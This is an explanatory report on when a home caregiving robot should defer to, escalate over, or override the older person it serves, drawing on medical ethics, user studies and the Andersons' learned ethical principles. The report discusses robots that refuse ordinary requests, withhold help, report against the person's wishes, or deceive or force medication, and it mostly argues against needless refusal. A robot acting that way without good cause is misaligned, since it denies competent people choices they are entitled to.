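# How a caregiving robot should decide when to defer to the person it cares for

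## The decision the robot faces

A caregiving robot is a machine that helps an old, ill or disabled adult with daily life. It may remind the person to take medicine, fetch a drink, watch for falls or help with getting out of bed. Many of its instructions come from the person it cares for, and some will seem bad for that person, such as refusing medicine, asking for whisky, or saying "stop" halfway through a move from bed to chair. Designers need a rule for when the robot should defer. Work on this question draws on medical ethics, since nurses have always had patients who decline treatment, and on the branch of computer science that studies how machines can learn what people want.

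Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives at home with a caregiving robot. At eight in the evening it brings her tablet and a glass of water, and she says she will not take the tablet. The robot estimates that she would be better off taking it. Nobody else is in the house. Robohub, a robotics news site, presented a similar case to its readers, in which Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses the medicine her robot reminds her to take, and the robot has to weigh its duty of care against her privacy and autonomy.

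### What the robot could do

The possible responses run from mild to severe.

| Response | In the tablet case |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | The robot puts the tablet away and drops the subject. |
| Ask again | It comes back with the tablet half an hour later. |
| Warn | It explains what missing the tablet may do. |
| Tell someone | It sends a message to her nurse or her daughter. |
| Withhold | It keeps the television off until she swallows the tablet. |
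| Deceive or force | It hides the tablet in her food, or holds her and puts it in her mouth. |

A robot *defers* when it does what the person wants, or stops on her order, although its own estimate favours something else. The simplest case is accepting her refusal. The robot can also ask again or warn her and still be deferring, as long as it accepts her no in the end. A robot that asks every five minutes until she gives in has not deferred. Even when the robot does defer, repeated requests and warnings can put pressure on her. Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home* discusses how pushy a reminding robot may become, and warns that the extreme is an authoritarian machine, the opposite of care.

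A robot *overrides* a person when it acts against her expressed wish or withholds what she asked for. The last two rows of the table are overrides. People seem especially wary of force from a machine. In experiments with 2,150 participants, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people were less accepting of forcible medication on a doctor's orders when the nurse was a robot than when the nurse was human.

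To *escalate* is to pass the decision to a human, such as a nurse, doctor or relative. Escalating can also override the person's wishes. If the woman says "and don't tell my daughter", a message to the daughter escalates the decision about the tablet but overrides the woman's wish about who should know.

### Paternalism

Several of these responses are paternalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the actor does it without that person's consent, and the actor does it only out of a belief that the person will be better off. Keeping the television off meets all three conditions. Calling the nurse because the care company requires it for its own records does not meet the third, though the woman may resent the call just as much.

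It is harder to say whether withholding something limits a person's liberty. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves open whether she limits his liberty at all. A robot that refuses to pour a drink raises the same question. The answer seems to depend largely on whether the person can reach the bottle without the robot's help. For someone who cannot leave the bed, the refusal has the same effect as locking the bottle away.

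People also disagree about how far paternalism may go. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody present can speak his language. A *soft* paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to hold him back even if he knows. Under soft paternalism, the robot may check that the woman knows what the tablet is for and has decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision now). If she does, the robot has to accept her answer.

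Much of the robotics literature on refusing commands starts from the example of a guide dog. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models such refusals mathematically, describes a dog that refuses its blind handler's command to step into a crosswalk because it knows about a danger the handler doesn't. This is close to the bridge example, since the handler wants to arrive alive and would presumably thank the dog. It only partly fits the woman of 82, who may know everything the robot knows about her tablet and still not want it.

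### Two errors

A *wrongful override* occurs when the robot overrides the person but should have deferred. *Wrongful deference* occurs when it defers but should have escalated or intervened. A robot can avoid either error completely by committing the other as often as possible. For example, a robot that always obeys never commits a wrongful override. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which presents a benchmark for robot refusals, includes an always-obey policy to measure the harm of blind obedience.

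The two errors still trade off between the extremes. Suppose the robot combines what it knows (the drug, the number of missed doses, how she sounds) into a score for how worrying a refusal is, and overrides whenever the score passes a cut-off. Suppose also that 10 of every 100 refusals should be overridden. With a low cut-off, the robot might override 30 of the 100, including 9 of those 10, which makes 21 wrongful overrides and 1 wrongful deference. With a higher cut-off, it might override only 8, including 5 of the 10, which makes 3 wrongful overrides and 5 wrongful deferences. These figures are invented, but in general moving the cut-off cannot reduce both errors at once. A better score can reduce both, but getting one usually means finding out why she is refusing, which takes time and questions and some loss of her privacy.

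Where should the cut-off lie? Let *p* be the robot's probability that deferring would be a mistake, *D* the harm if it wrongly defers, and *O* the harm if it wrongly overrides. Overriding has the lower expected harm when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, that is, when *p* > *O* / (*O* + *D*).

If wrongly deferring and wrongly overriding would do equal harm, the robot should override only when it is more than 50% sure that deferring is a mistake. If wrongly deferring would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%. If wrongly overriding would do nine times as much harm, it rises to 90%. A needless call to a nurse normally does less harm than a needless override, so the robot can be less sure when it calls one, provided the nurse can put things right in time.

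The weak point is *O*, because nobody has a unit for the harm of having a machine overrule you in your own kitchen, whereas a doctor can at least say something about the harm of a missed tablet. The underlying problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that if a person's good includes respect for her as an independent agent, then whether interference leaves her better off is partly a question of values. Followers of Kant often go further and reject the calculation because it treats an adult's right to decide as a quantity to be traded against others.

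### The same refusal with two different tablets

Suppose the tablet is vitamin D, and the woman takes it to guard against falls. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force advises against this for people aged 60 or older who live at home, in its draft recommendation *Vitamin D, Calcium, or Combined Supplementation for the Primary Prevention of Falls* (2024). Across eight trials with 36,744 participants, the risk of falling with the supplement was 0.99 times the risk without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The supplements also caused kidney stones in about 2 more people per 1,000. The draft does not apply to people with osteoporosis or a vitamin D deficiency, so the robot would need to know whether she has either. If she has neither, *D* is close to zero, so the robot should put the pill away, and even a message to her daughter would be hard to justify.

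Now suppose the tablet is an anti-seizure drug for epilepsy. According to *Anti-seizure medication* (2026), a leaflet from the British charity Epilepsy Society, occasionally missing one dose is unlikely to cause a seizure in most people. But in some people missed doses can cause status epilepticus, in which a seizure lasts five minutes or more, or seizures follow one another without recovery in between. This can cause permanent brain damage or death. Stopping the drug suddenly can also make seizures return, or come more often and last longer. If the person refuses once after months of regular doses, the robot should probably ask about it and record the refusal, but if they refuse for a third evening in a row, it should quickly contact a nurse or doctor.

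No fixed response is right in both variants. Always accepting her refusal would fail the woman on that third evening. Always calling the nurse would mean reporting her for skipping a pill that a national panel advises against. Always continuing to ask could also do harm. For a drug taken twice a day, the Epilepsy Society generally advises taking a late dose only within six hours of the due time and otherwise waiting for the next one, so a robot still asking at three in the morning would be urging her to do the wrong thing. The robot could also be wrong about whether she has missed a dose. The leaflet warns that people sometimes take too much because they forget an earlier dose, and if the woman took her tablet at seven, while the robot was charging in another room, she is right to refuse.

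High stakes alone do not justify overriding her either. According to the same leaflet, a specialist may recommend treatment, but the choice is ultimately the patient's. A large *D* is a strong reason to involve a human, but a much weaker reason for a robot to use pressure or force.

### Commands, refusals and orders to stop

In the tablet case, the woman is refusing help. If the robot defers to her, she is left as she would have been without the robot, and any harm comes from her illness, often slowly enough for someone to step in. To override her, the robot has to pressure her or handle her body.

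When a person orders the robot to act, obeying makes it part of the cause of what happens. In an extreme example, Ramanayake (2022) asks whether a robot that carries patients should obey a bedridden man who orders it to drop him from the balcony. Ordinary commands are harder to judge. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll on cases such as Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke, and tells his robot to bring him junk food. Opinion depended partly on who owned the robot. A cautious refusal may leave a man in Jack's position with no way to get food that people without a stroke eat every day without asking anyone's permission.

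A robot's refusal need not be final. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), whose examples include a robot that will not fetch a beer for an alcoholic, assumes a chain of command through which the user can overrule the machine's objection. The robot then objects once and obeys if the person insists, which works much better in the beer case than in the balcony case. A robot can also propose an alternative, as in one scenario in *When Robots Say No*, where a robot declines to lift an overloaded crate and offers to bring a dolly. Jack's robot could likewise propose a different meal.

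When the person tells the robot to stop, it is already doing something, often to her body. The presumption that it should yield is strongest here, because she may feel pain that its sensors miss. But stopping the wrong way can be dangerous. If the robot is holding her above the bed, it must lower her at once, without first arguing about whether the transfer was going well, because it can't safely let go or leave her in the air.

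### What care robots do now

Most care robots in use do simple tasks. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the New Hampshire home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and his wife Brenda. It gives reminders about meals and medicine and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, yes or no. The standard model, which costs nearly $30,000, can also fetch a bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. Brenda now leaves her husband with the robot when she goes shopping. If he refuses his medicine while she is out, only the robot is there to respond, as with the 82-year-old woman.

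Other robots mainly talk. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and colleagues, describes a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a humanoid robot trained for conversation and emotional support. Many of them worried about patronizing language, which suggests that even a mild "are you sure?" can grate. The researchers say that one problem such robots still have to handle is when to dispense medicine that a patient has not requested.

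Lifting is less common, though engineers have built robots that can lift a person, including the Japanese prototype RIBA. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that caregivers want such machines to assist with mobility, while older people want help preventing falls. Monitoring is already routine in some places. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes sensors in the homes of more than 600 older people living alone in the Chinese city of Hefei. If a door does not move for over 24 hours, the system sends an alert, and relatives, community workers and local officials share responsibility for responding.

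The automatic medicine dispenser is the closest match to the tablet case, though it is a much simpler machine. City of Reykjavík's *Medication dispensers* explains that home care staff load the device with two to four weeks of doses, and that it reminds the user by sound or voice and notifies staff if a dose is not taken on time. The health service in North Iceland has worked the same way since 2022, according to Island.is's *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value*. The device there is made by Evondos, and the Parkinson's UK guide to the brand notes that it acts as a locked medicine cabinet after a missed dose. The guide puts the number of doses dispensed at over 30 million. Two of the responses in the table, telling someone and withholding, are therefore already in use. The rule behind them is crude, because a missed dose triggers the notification whether the user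 forgot, fell or decided not to take it.

Overriding a person by physical action is rarer, and the known examples come from outside caregiving. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) cites underwater, land and aerial vehicles that can override a human operator's instructions, mainly in navigation.

### Where a rule could come from

To do better than the dispenser, the robot needs a way to decide how much weight a refusal deserves. Researchers have considered five sources of guidance. Ethicists can judge a set of cases, and a program can extract a rule from those on which they agree. Surveys can establish which robot actions the public would accept. Observation can reveal social norms, the rules of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow them and expect the same of them. Parents give way to their children or overrule them many times a day, and a robot could learn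 from the pattern, though a woman of 82 has good reason to object to being compared to a child. The robot can also learn from what she has taken, refused and asked for on other evenings.

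## Whose wishes count, and what the robot does by default

Before designers can take a rule from any of these sources, they have to decide whose instructions the robot follows. The person it cares for is the obvious candidate, but a relative, a nurse or doctor, and whoever paid for the robot may also expect it to obey them. Designers also have to choose what the robot does by default when no rule covers the case or these people disagree.

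Doing nothing is a less safe default than it looks, because its effect depends on what the person wants. If the robot does nothing when the 82-year-old woman refuses her tablet, it defers to her, but if it does nothing when she asks for a glass of sherry, it overrides her. A robot that does nothing whenever it is unsure will therefore respect most refusals but leave most requests unmet.

### The argument for putting the person first

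The fullest argument for obeying the person herself comes from ACCOMPANY, a project funded by the European Union. It adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a companion for older people who live alone. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, set out the project's ethical framework, which lists six values that such a robot should promote:

- *Autonomy*: setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them.
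- *Independence*: carrying out those choices without needing other people's permission, help or resources.
- *Enablement*: having the means to reach one's goals.
- *Safety*: being able to avoid pain and harm.
- *Privacy*: going about one's life unobserved.
- *Social connectedness*: regular contact with friends and family, and safe ways to meet strangers of one's own choosing.

Autonomy, which is making your own choices, is easy to confuse with independence, which is being able to act on them without help. Sorell and Draper give the example of a man who chooses to be a sailor but needs a shipping company to hire him. Similarly, a woman who cannot leave her bed needs the robot to bring her a drink, but this doesn't give anyone else the right to decide whether she has one.

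When the values conflict, autonomy normally comes first. Sorell and Draper start from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but she doesn't get to decide whom he sees, even if she disapproves of his friends. Anyone who wants to treat an older man differently has to show that something about age makes him less able to run his own life. Forgetfulness and poor mobility aren't enough, because nobody thinks they disqualify a younger person. So unless the older man has a cognitive impairment, he keeps the right to make his own mistakes.

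Sorell and Draper argue that the robot should refuse the man who orders it to drop him from a balcony, because it normally cannot tell whether such a request is competent. They don't think this shows that safety outranks autonomy, since most risks are nothing like this one. An older woman may prefer a week of bruises to staying in her chair or using a walking frame, and people routinely let younger adults make that sort of choice. In the earlier formula, a bruise is a small *D*. If stopping her would do four times as much harm as the bruise, the robot should stop her only when it is more than 80% sure that she will fall. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high threshold for interfering, because a cautious enough safety regime would leave an old person with no choices.

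Under this framework, the user should be able to switch off prompts about the walking frame. If a pipe floods the kitchen, the robot can cut the water supply, but it should then ask her what to do next rather than phone an outsider. A sensor that notices a missed tablet should alert her and leave the decision with her, which is the reverse of how the Icelandic dispensers work. Her orders take priority over a visitor's. Her choice also takes priority over social contact, since a robot that promotes contact for its own sake could give power to busybodies.

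Sorell and Draper allow exceptions. The robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes. It may also decline to do something she could do for herself, if that keeps her able to do it. In that case, they suggest looking to what she agreed to when the robot arrived. Relatives and other carers may also have legitimate claims, but the burden of proof is generally on them.

The argument seems strong for the limited group of people it covers. ACCOMPANY designed its robot for users with moderate physical disability and almost full cognitive function. Sorell and Draper say that these users don't face the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence, but many of the people who most need a care robot will face it.

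### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

The strongest opposing case comes from the same project. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. Their main example is Louis, a fictional man of 75 who falls about once a week and won't let the robot tell anyone. He usually gets up with the robot's help, but once he lay on a cold floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent several days in bed.

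An automatic alert would have taken away Louis's control over one piece of information, but it might have spared him those days in bed. A worse fall could put him in a care home, where other people would decide when he eats and goes to bed. Someone who cares only about Louis's autonomy could therefore favour the alert. The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on ranking safety above freedom.

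This argument can justify far too much. Exercise, a low-salt diet and an early night all help people stay independent, so a robot could enforce any of them in the name of future freedom. The argument also weakens with age, since having more choices at 90 is worth less to a woman of 82 who may not live that long. It is strongest when the harm is serious and fairly likely and the restriction is small. A fall alert that sounds only when Louis stays down meets those conditions, but making him wear a helmet indoors would not.

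Jenkins and Draper also argue that carers' interests sometimes take precedence. After the bad fall, Louis's daughters-in-law took turns sitting with him during the day. He also plays online poker through the robot and often loses, and his family could inherit the debts. Jenkins and Draper regard leisure gambling as a fairly trivial interest that should give way to a relative's interest in avoiding debt. Louis might not consider it trivial. A relative who blocks the poker site may also be protecting an inheritance, as several paid carers in the project's focus groups suspected.

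### A robot that asks the caregiver

Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, propose a different arrangement for senior living communities. Staff give the robot its tasks, and it checks with a caregiver when a resident asks for something outside her prescribed care. If a resident with diabetes asks for candy, for example, the robot tells her it has to check and then asks the caregiver. It can also ask how to handle similar requests in future, so it should need to ask less often as it learns the answers.

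The design's advantages are that a human makes the hard decision and the resident knows the robot is consulting someone. Checking makes sense when a mistake could be dangerous, such as when a person who has trouble swallowing asks for an ordinary drink but her care plan requires thickened ones. Checking is harder to justify for the candy, because an adult with diabetes who lives alone can buy sweets without asking anyone, and moving into a residence doesn't obviously change her right to eat them.

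In this report's terms, the robot escalates the decision and overrides the resident while she waits. The wait could be long. Stegner and Mutlu watched caregivers in the assisted-living section leave residents halfway through a task because someone else had called, and every caregiver named time management as a problem. That section had at least one caregiver for every ten residents. If each resident made, say, three unusual requests in a shift, a caregiver with ten residents would have to answer 30 extra questions. A tired caregiver would probably start saying no or ignoring the questions.

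The evidence for the design is thin because the study involved only seven caregivers, all women, at one facility in the Midwestern United States. Stegner and Mutlu observed some of them at work and interviewed five, but did not ask residents or families for their views. All but one of the caregivers who discussed commanding the robot wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. Yet in their own work, these caregivers tended to defer to residents. They asked permission before routine tasks, and one resident gave her caregiver a list of things to do before bed, including cleaning her catheter bag and closing the closet door. A robot that checked every unusual request with staff would give residents less say than they had with these caregivers.

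### What older people and carers want

ACCOMPANY also sought views on its framework from people who might live or work with such a robot. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The participants were 55 older people aged 62 to 95, 30 informal carers such as relatives and friends, and 38 paid carers. Each group discussed the same four stories, one of which was Louis's. In the others, Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's prompts to walk, then tells her nurse that she is moving more. Frank, 89, doesn't want to join the online fishing forum that his daughter has found for him. Nina, 70, has a robot that withholds help until she asks politely.

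Participants looked for a compromise first. When none was available, the older people tended to think the person's wishes should prevail. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were the least willing to give in. One imagined telling Louis that a fall alert was the minimum if he wanted their support to stay at home. Overall, participants tended to rank autonomy above the other values, except for safety when there was a risk of serious harm.

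Falls were the clearest exception. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should summon help whether or not Louis wanted it to. Most participants would give him time to get up first, and some would let him choose whom it called, but they would not let him switch the alert off entirely. They were much less willing to let the robot withhold things. Marie's nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen for her drinks, and participants worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch them and she refused to get up.

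Participants often disagreed because they pictured the robot in different jobs. *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) quotes a French group that wondered whether the robot was like a food processor or more like a carer. "It's not a Moulinex mixer!" one of them said. People who thought of the robot as a servant expected it to do as Louis told it, while those who thought of it as a nurse didn't expect it to set up a poker game.

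Draper and colleagues point out that a competent patient may refuse any treatment a nurse or doctor offers but cannot demand whatever she likes. A robot that followed this rule would let the person refuse the tablet but could still decline to pour the sherry. The rule is attractive for medical requests, but it fits ordinary life badly when the person, like Jack, has no other way to get what the robot withholds. Some participants accepted blocking the poker site because Louis could still gamble in other ways.

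"The family" is also too vague to specify whose instructions the robot should follow. Jenkins and Draper report that participants in all three kinds of group often thought Louis's sons should decide, even though his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. Many also thought the women should have asked a doctor or other medical staff before taking away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. Some worried that he would respond by walking with no support at all.

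These focus groups are good evidence of how people reason, but weaker evidence of how many hold each view. The researchers did not count opinions, and they recruited largely from the project's existing user panels. They also wrote the stories to set the six values against one another, which Draper and Sorell acknowledge almost certainly biased the results.

A later study, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025), found the same broad priority in a nursing home. The researchers interviewed people about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees picked the three most important values from 14 cards and explained their choices. The researchers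 also ran two group discussions and showed residents a real robot in one of them.

All five groups agreed that if a resident refuses to go to therapy, the refusal stands. But the caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident before accepting a refusal, which the residents did not stress. One therapist explained that staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could recognize when two more sentences would help. Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of refusals.

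With only five residents, the difference could easily be chance, but it is the pattern one would expect, since residents are the ones who would have to listen to the coaxing. The difference also affects the robot's default, because "autonomy first" could mean that the robot accepts the first no, or that it accepts the third no after two attempts at persuasion. The 18 other participants seem to have had something like the second meaning in mind.

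There was less agreement on whether residents may walk back from therapy alone. Some residents wanted to, but one caregiver said that safety had to come first for those who could not judge the danger. On that view, the answer depends on the resident's decision-making capacity. Another resident wanted to be able to trust the robot's decisions. Putting the person first must also allow for this, because some people would rather hand over a decision than make it.

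### Does paying for the robot matter?

A daughter, a hospital or an insurer may have paid for the robot, and many people seem to think that this gives the buyer a say. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, polled the public on this in *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot*, and *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reported the results from 325 responses. Both appeared on Robohub. Besides Jack and his junk food, the poll described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink.

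| Who owns the robot | Respondents who said it should obey at least some of the time |
| --- | --- |
| The patient | More than three quarters |
| Someone else | Less than half |

Almost half of the respondents who said the robot should always obey a patient who owns it switched to "never" when someone else owned it. Those who answered "never" for a patient-owned robot did not change their answer. The pattern was the same for Emma and Jack. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision.

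So ownership sways people's judgments, including, it seems, those of some people who think it shouldn't. The figures don't show what the wider public believes, because the poll was open to any reader who chose to answer. "At least some of the time" is also a loose category, which puts someone who would allow Emma one drink a week together with someone who would never refuse her. (Surveys can also produce much more specific rules, which a later section covers.)

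The buyer has a weak claim to control the robot. A daughter who buys her mother a wheelchair doesn't get to decide where it goes. A robot that fetches and carries does for a frail person what her own arms and legs used to do, so controlling it comes close to controlling her. A health service that lends robots has a somewhat better claim, because it has to share a limited supply among many people. Many participants in the ACCOMPANY groups thought it reasonable for a funder to take the robot back from someone who would not cooperate with it, but that is different from using the robot to control how someone spends the evening.

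In a 2021 competition, four graduate students at the University of Toronto entered JEEVES, a robot built for a household with a single mother, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. JEEVES answered only to the mother and acted as an extension of her. It would not deliver alcohol while she was out, and it would hand her gun only to her. According to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), the organizers polled 172 people about the design. About 43% found it effective, roughly 40% were undecided, and about 18% thought it neither effective nor relatable. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good.

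The judges liked the simplicity of the rules but asked what would happen if the mother was drunk, or had bought the robot with a girlfriend who disagreed with her. One asked whether JEEVES should still keep the gun from the daughter if an armed thief broke in. Any robot that obeys one person has similar problems, including one that obeys only the woman it cares for, since she can also be drunk or confused. But the mother's bad decision about alcohol may harm her daughter, whereas most of the harm from a competent 82-year-old woman's bad decision about her own tablet falls on her. The poll therefore counts more strongly against giving control to a relative than against giving it to the person receiving care.

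### A daughter's robot in her mother's home

Suppose the daughter of the 82-year-old woman bought the robot and set it up. She gave it three instructions: no alcohol, always the walking frame, and a message to her after every fall. Her mother has decision-making capacity and agreed to none of this. A nurse visits twice a week and has written a care plan that requires the frame but doesn't mention alcohol. One evening the mother asks for a glass of sherry. Later she gets up without the frame, slips, is back on her feet within a minute, and tells the robot not to mention it to anyone.

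| Default | The sherry | The walking frame | The fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the mother | Brings it | Reminds her, unless she has switched reminders off | Tells nobody |
| Obey the buyer | Refuses | Keeps telling her to use it | Messages the daughter |
| Ask the caregiver | Says it must check, and messages the nurse | Follows the care plan and reminds her | Reports it to the nurse |
| Follow a prior agreement | Does what the mother agreed to, if they discussed alcohol | Reminds her as often as she accepted | Calls someone only if she stays down longer than the agreed time |

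Obeying the buyer gives the worst result. The robot overrides the mother about the sherry and the fall, and nags her about the frame, only because the daughter bought it. The daughter may well be right that the sherry is a bad idea, but before the robot came she would have had to persuade her mother.

Obeying the mother is the right choice this evening. It could be the wrong choice on another evening, if the sherry would react badly with a new medicine or if she asked for a sixth glass. The robot could reduce that risk by telling her about the medicine and, if she still wanted the drink, checking whether she understood.

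Asking the caregiver works only if someone is there to reply. At eight in the evening the nurse has probably gone home, so the person has to wait until morning for the sherry. If nobody answers, the robot needs a second default, which raises the original question again. It makes more sense to ask the caregiver only about requests that could do serious harm, and to have someone on call for them.

A prior agreement is the best guide in the situations it covers. Draper and Sorell propose that before a robot arrives, its future user should learn what it can do, say which functions she wants, and find out how she can refuse or withdraw cooperation. She should normally be able to veto the sharing of her data with particular people, and a trial period would let her find out what living with the robot is like. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction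 for AI systems in general, between guidance that users authorize to serve their own longer-term goals and goals that someone else sets for them. The fall alert limits the mother's autonomy much less if she chooses it herself than if her daughter installs it.

The mother might accept any agreement if the alternative is a care home, so her signature proves little unless she could have said no. She may also change her mind, and Jenkins and Draper suggest revisiting such decisions at intervals. For everyday matters like the sherry, what she wants tonight should probably count for more than a form she signed in March.

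No agreement covers everything, either. Suppose the mother asks the robot to steady a step stool while she changes a light bulb, which nobody has discussed. A robot that obeys her holds the stool, perhaps after offering to call a neighbour. One that obeys the daughter has no instruction to follow, and if it guesses from the daughter's general caution, it will refuse. One that defers to the nurse messages the nurse and waits. Refusing may not make the mother safer, because she can climb up anyway with nobody holding the stool, much as Louis might have tried to walk without his sticks.

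When no rule applies and the person has capacity, the evidence and arguments favour doing what she asks and accepting what she refuses. The robot should make an exception only to prevent serious harm that may be hard to undo, to protect other people, or when she has agreed to it. The fall alert is the hardest case. Most ACCOMPANY participants would keep a minimum alert even if she objected. The argument from future autonomy supports sending one over her objection if she cannot get up, but not if she has already recovered from the fall.

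Whatever the robot does by default, the daughter can still take it away. If the mother knows that having one more glass of sherry could mean losing the machine that helps her out of her chair, she isn't free to ask for the sherry, even if the robot would always bring it. An agreement should therefore also cover removing the robot. Draper and Sorell suggest that a user who repeatedly breaks the agreement should have an interview where she can see and discuss the evidence. The same protection would suit a robot bought by a relative, ideally with someone other than that relative leading the interview.

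## Learning the rule from cases on which ethicists agree

A robot that makes exceptions for serious harm needs a way to weigh harm against autonomy. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on this since the early 2000s. They start from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and that any of them can give way to another. For example, it is right to break a trivial promise if doing so prevents a lot of harm. Defenders of this view have offered no general rule for such conflicts, but they say the answer is often obvious in the particular case. The Andersons proposed collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program find a rule that fits them all.

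### Turning a refusal into numbers

The method describes every action by its ethically relevant *features*, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. Each feature has a *duty* either to minimize it (harm) or to maximize it (respect for autonomy). The degree to which an action satisfies or violates a duty is scored as a whole number, positive if it satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The method represents an *action* as a list of these scores, one for each duty.

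Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives an example close to the tablet case. A patient refuses medicine, and the robot can either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or keep quiet.

| | Minimize harm | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify | 1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 |

A *case* is the better action's scores minus the other action's scores. Here the Andersons take preventing harm to be more important, so notifying is better and the case is (2, −2). Subtracting in the opposite order gives the reversed case, (−2, 2), which the finished rule has to reject.

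The rule, which the Andersons call a *principle*, consists of one or more clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for the difference on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the bounds in at least one clause. A negative bound allows the preferable action to be worse on that duty by up to that amount. The Andersons proved in 2006 that a simpler system, which multiplies each duty by a fixed weight and adds up the results, cannot capture how the duties interact.

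### How the learner raises the bounds

The Andersons' program GenEth finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. Anderson and Anderson (2014) demonstrate it on a car that can take control from its driver, and so must also decide when to defer. In one case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in control. In another, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, so the car should take over. In each case, both actions score the same on preventing a collision, so the decision depends on two other duties.

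| Case | Better action | Stay in lane | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing lanes | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 2 |
| Drifting | Take control | 2 | −2 |

The learner then works as follows:

1. It starts with one clause and sets both bounds as low as they can go, at (−2, −2). Every comparison meets them, so each action counts as preferable to every other.
2. Given the lane-changing case, it must reject the reversed case, (0, −2). It raises the autonomy bound to −1, which is enough.
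3. Given the drifting case as well, it starts again and must reject both reversed cases, (0, −2) and (−2, 2). Bounds of (−1, −1) do this, but they also exclude the drifting case itself, (2, −2).
4. To cover the drifting case, it adds another clause at (−2, −2) and raises the lane bound. A bound of 0 would still let in (0, −2), so it stops at 1.

The resulting principle has two clauses, (−1, −1) and (1, −2). An action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on each duty, or if it is at least 1 point better at staying in the lane, regardless of its effect on the driver's autonomy.

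The learner raises the bounds only as far as the cases require. The principle therefore covers many comparisons that nobody has discussed, and some of its early answers are silly. For example, after these two cases, an action that is 1 point worse on both duties still ties with the alternative. Further cases remove such mistakes. GenEth suggests what kind of case to add next, but an ethicist has to supply it.

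GenEth also detects contradictions. Suppose an ethicist gives the same scores to refusing a vitamin D pill and refusing an anti-seizure tablet, but wants the robot to accept the first refusal and call a nurse about the second. The program can't satisfy both verdicts, so the ethicist has to add a duty that separates the cases or use a wider range of scores, such as −2 for the harm of missing the anti-seizure drug. This seems to be the most useful part of the method, because it makes people say exactly how two refusals differ.

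### From a medical adviser to a care robot

The Andersons' first medical system, MedEthEx (2006), advised health care workers. It dealt with cases in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Moral Machines*). From a few cases, MedEthEx learned that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good. A refusal might not be fully autonomous if, for example, the patient has misunderstood the treatment.

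EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", applied the same method to medication reminders. By 2010 the Andersons had put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk and email an overseer. According to Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, which the Andersons wrote, the overseer would typically be a doctor and gave the robot five pieces of information:

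- when the patient should take the medicine
- the most harm that could result from missing it
- how long that harm would take to develop
- the most good the medicine could do
- how long it would take to lose that benefit

The robot recalculated its scores as time passed. It reminded the patient when doing so became preferable to waiting, and it notified the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

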